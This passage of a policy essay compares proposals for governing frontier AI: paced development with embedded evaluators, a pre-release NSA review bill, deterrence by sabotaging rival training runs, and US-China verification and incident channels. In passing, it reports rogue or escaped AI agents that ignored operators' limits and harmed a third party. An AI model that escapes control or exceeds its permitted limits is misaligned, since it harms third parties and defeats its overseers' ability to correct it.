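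The rule also reduces the US lead most at that point. If Chinese companies had equally useful models and no waiting period, delaying three generations of American models by 72 days each would use up about seven months of the lead. Before AI reached that stage, the United States would need either a longer lead or for China to have a similar rule.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its competitors have not obviously slowed down. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

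### Who would set the pace

Sam Altman of OpenAI supported Amodei's September essay and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the essay. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan, and Sinha added that nobody had specified a rate of progress.

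Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and refused to slow down. China's state-run Global Times accused Amodei of trying to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", in a passage quoted in Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Many critics suspect a cartel. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) points out that when competitors in any other industry agree on how fast to improve their products, economists call it a cartel. It takes the first step, admitting evaluators, more seriously than the other two because that step requires Anthropic to spend money and give up secrecy, whereas the others would also bind its competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* expects that heavy rules will keep new companies out of the market.

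These critics may be right about who would profit, but a rule can help established companies and still reduce the danger. In Gan's model of competition among American companies, a common limit makes everyone safer, but no company has a reason to adopt it alone. The better response to the suspicion is to let the government set the limit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues against leaving the decision to Amodei, whose company is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei also prefers regulation, because it would cover companies that refuse to cooperate.

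David Sacks argues that companies can slow down without anyone's permission, and that legal liability already gives them a reason to prevent misalignment. Sinha points out that the agents at Hugging Face harmed a third party, so OpenAI's customers had little reason to punish the company. A court can make a company pay for such harm, but only afterwards, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

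The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Sinha notes that those supervisors work for the government. Anthropic chooses its own evaluators and keeps a limited power to redact what they publish. One of them is the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic will pay $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A public body could choose and pay the evaluators instead. This would solve the payment problem, but companies would still want to protect their secrets.

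Setting a pace also requires a way to measure it. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. A fixed waiting period avoids part of this difficulty, because an inspector needs to know only when a company finished a model and what the company used it for.

### Compulsory review before release

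Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House of Representatives on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would have the Commerce Department work with the Pentagon, the NSA and other officials to write rules for the most powerful models. Developers would then have to give the NSA access to each covered model, and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before releasing it or deploying a substantially changed version.

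The NSA would have 30 days to find out whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take another 30. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

The sponsors do not dispute that the United States has to compete with China. Gottheimer has also introduced a bill to keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices. He and Lawler deny that a short delay would harm security more than a review could improve it. The delay would reduce the American lead only slightly as long as developers could keep training their next models during a review.

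The review works only if the NSA has enough staff to finish on time. Suppose it has one team that needs 30 days for each model, and Google submits all four of its autumn models at once. Even with the extension, the team would finish only two, the first on day 30 and the second on day 60, and Google could release the others without a review. Congress could also let models go unreviewed by underfunding the NSA, without repealing the review requirement.

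The strongest objection is that officials could abuse this power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made this objection to Amodei's plan, complaining that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The administration's feud with Anthropic makes this a practical concern. The deadline gives developers some protection, because an official couldn't block a model by ignoring the application. But an official could still make an unreasonable recommendation before the deadline, so developers would also need published criteria and a way to appeal.

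Like the June procedure, the review could miss a model that ignores its operators' limits but has no dangerous skills. Gottheimer listed accountability for rogue agents as one of the subjects the next Congress could legislate on.

The bill went to the Energy and Commerce and the Intelligence committees. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Support from both parties and a focus on national security improve its chances in the new Congress. But Trump ruled out compulsory review in his June order. If he vetoed the bill, two-thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override him, so it is unlikely to become law soon unless he changes his mind or another serious incident increases support in Congress.

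### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They doubt that any country could get far enough ahead to dominate the others, and they expect rivals to attack a project that threatens to give one state a monopoly on power.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence it calls "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Suppose Chinese spies learn that an American project is close to superintelligence. China will be at America's mercy if the project succeeds, and in danger too if the Americans lose control of the system. Either prospect gives China a reason to sabotage the project, first by secretly corrupting a training run and, as a last resort, by bombing the data centres.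 The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. If both governments know this, neither should try for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that rivals will compete and that superintelligence would bring enormous power. They argue that no country could safely keep a decisive lead, because the more it stood to gain from that lead, the stronger its rivals' reason to attack. They still want the United States to adopt AI in its armed forces and make advanced chips at home. They would also keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, protecting model weights and having companies block malicious use.

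This arrangement could prevent a bid for dominance only if each side could detect one in time, damage it badly enough and avoid a wider war. Detection is the condition least likely to be met. Under nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, but a saboteur has to act first, on a guess about what its rival will soon be able to do. Spies looking for a project to sabotage would also face a problem Sinha raised about Amodei's speed limit, which is that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks, from outside, like one where it is answering questions about recipes.

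False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose 5% of a rival's large projects are bids for dominance, and spies detect 80% of those but also wrongly suspect 10% of the ordinary projects. About 70% of the suspected projects would then be ordinary. A government that attacked every suspected project would mostly hit companies that threatened nobody, and it might start a war while trying to prevent one.

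Hendrycks and colleagues call the arrangement only "potentially stable" and propose ways to steady it. Governments would announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. Letting rivals see inside conflicts with their advice to protect model weights, since good security keeps out foreign spies as well as terrorists. Inspectors could count a data centre's chips and check their use without copying the weights, but the two governments would have to agree on the inspections. An arrangement meant for governments that don't trust each other would then need some of the cooperation that a treaty requires.

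### Two programmes of reform

The America First Policy Institute keeps dominance as the aim but wants the government to take the dangers of AI more seriously. Mahmood (2026), in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, rejects "safetyism" and "doomerism" but warns that malfunctions could grow as agents take on more important work. He wants the government to:

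- hire AI experts, test frontier models independently and follow their abilities as they develop;
- speed up adoption and remove rules that slow the building of infrastructure;
- keep AI from adversaries through better security, stricter export controls and tools to track and "potentially disable" dangerous foreign projects;
- prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks and pandemics, and require adversaries to prove that they are not using AI to threaten Americans.

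Mahmood accepts that rivals will keep developing AI and that leading brings security, but he says there is "no guarantee" that America will keep its lead. He estimates that open-weight models catch up with the frontier in three months on average, after which criminals and terrorists can use them. If so, speed alone gives defenders very little time, which supports his case for testing and preparation.

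Mahmood's plan would succeed only if China accepted demands that the United States doesn't accept itself. China is unlikely to open its data centres to inspectors while the United States works on ways to disable them. Mahmood could reply that the leading country can ask for more, and that methods for verifying Chinese promises would also work on American ones. This is a good argument for developing the methods, but China would probably agree to use them only if the United States were inspected too.

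The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes no side on dominance. In it, Mingyan Liu proposes two changes to the voluntary testing that Trump ordered in June. The director of the NSA now both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. Liu would have the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, and have NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive new models early.

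These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that another assessor takes more time and money but considers both manageable. Her proposal consists mostly of a second opinion and a published list of requirements, so it tests the claim that safety always slows a country down.

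The main objection is that these centres depend on government contracts, many from the Pentagon, so they may hesitate to contradict it. Even so, they could catch technical mistakes, and officials would find a written disagreement harder to ignore than an unrecorded one. Testing would still be voluntary and limited to hacking, so Liu's reforms would make the June procedure more trustworthy but not much broader.

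### Agreement with China

If China's developers took the same precautions, the United States could slow down without losing its lead. In May 2026 the two governments held their first official talks about AI since 2024. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to set up a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for AI-related incidents, according to IANS. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. Amodei later praised the White House for the incident hotline. The September agreement commits the two governments to talk and to warn each other, but it doesn't limit what either may build.

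A US-China channel for reporting AI incidents could keep Beijing from mistaking an escaped American agent for a deliberate attack, but only if Washington learned of the escape quickly. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. For the channel to be fast enough, American companies would have to monitor their agents closely and report escapes to their own government immediately, and Chinese companies would have to do the same.

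Amodei's model for an agreement to limit the speed of AI self-improvement is SALT, the American-Soviet talks that limited nuclear missiles. Sinha objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can measure the rate of self-improvement from outside. He prefers the precedent of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them.

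Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications. It would limit the scale of AI training and ban some kinds of research. Verification is central to the plan because the parties don't trust each other.

Inspectors could check a limit on training more easily than a limit on progress, because large training runs need many chips. Inspectors would have to know where the chips are and how they are being used. Counting the chips would not be enough, because 10,000 chips running for 100 days do as much computation as 100,000 running for 10 days. A ban on research would be even harder to check, since a small team can develop a better algorithm without a large data centre.

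The United States can't easily force China to accept inspections. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that Beijing now has "sharper retaliatory tools", such as its control over exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need. China would therefore have to want an agreement to inspections for its own safety. It might, since a misaligned system would endanger both countries, but only if it believed that the danger is real and that Washington isn't using it as a pretext to keep China behind.

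### The case for ending the race

Some people think the two goals can't be reconciled while the race continues. Some of them predict a disaster even if an American superintelligence is safe and obedient. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union could tolerate American advantages because even a weaker nuclear force could destroy American cities. If a superintelligence threatened to take that protection away from China, Chinese leaders might attack first, so the United States would be in the most danger when it was about to win.

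*The Hopium Wars*, an essay from October 2024, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It predicts that machines would be the only winners of a race to artificial general intelligence, and therefore argues that racing is against American security interests, whatever one thinks of China.

Under both arguments, being first would not make the country secure. Few of their supporters want the United States to stop developing AI alone. Astral Codex Ten quotes Pause AI, which campaigns to halt AI development, as asking mainly for an international treaty that China would also sign. Others want the United States to make the first commitments, to show that it isn't about to dominate China and to remove China's reason to hurry.

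The argument about a Chinese attack depends on several uncertain assumptions: that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that China's leaders would believe this in time, and that they would prefer nuclear war to inferiority. Some supporters of a moratorium also accept that governments might have to enforce it with nuclear threats, which could bring back the danger of war. They answer that a moratorium would at least give governments years to build an inspection agency and investigate false alarms. That is a real advantage over a confrontation in the last weeks of a race, but it does not show that China would sign.

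Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei exaggerates the Chinese threat and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound everyone. If Amodei would, he and the supporters of a halt disagree mainly about what governments can achieve. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns against assuming that the current lack of political will is permanent, since attitudes could change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

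### Which proposals fit together

| Proposal | Would the US try to stay ahead? | Does it need China's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's first two steps | Yes | No |
| American AI Security Act | Yes | No |
| Mahmood's strategy | Yes, decisively | Only for verification |
| Liu's testing reforms | Either way | No |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Yes, but without a monopoly | Restraint and some openness |
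| Incident channel | Either way | Yes |
| A halt to the race | No | Yes |

The domestic measures can support one another. Liu's research centres could help the NSA meet the deadlines in the American AI Security Act. Embedded evaluators could watch internal tests, which a review before release would miss. If companies also had to report escapes quickly, officials would have information to send through the channel to Beijing. The government could do all of this without first deciding whether it wants a permanent lead.

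In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues combine many of these ideas. They would extend the US lead over China, give the government a better view of automated AI research, develop verification technology and prepare for diplomacy. They are unsure whether slowing down would be worthwhile. They would first define when automated research becomes severely dangerous, and only beyond that point give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. Such a threshold would give a government a point at which to use its lead, which a policy of simply staying ahead does not provide.

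Other combinations of proposals conflict. A country can't promise both to halt frontier development and to stay decisively ahead in it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage the kind of decisive lead that Mahmood proposes. Amodei's proposal has a milder version of the same problem, because a larger lead may make China less likely to trust a later offer to slow down together.

Chip controls help every plan that depends on an American lead. A government could offer to relax them in return for inspections, but it can't trade them away and keep relying on them. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes avoiding such bargaining between two powers by giving authority over the most dangerous systems to a body with wider legitimacy, working with the United Nations. That body would find verification as technically difficult as American or Chinese inspectors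 would. Better verification would therefore help Mahmood, Amodei and the supporters of a halt, and governments could fund it before choosing among their plans.
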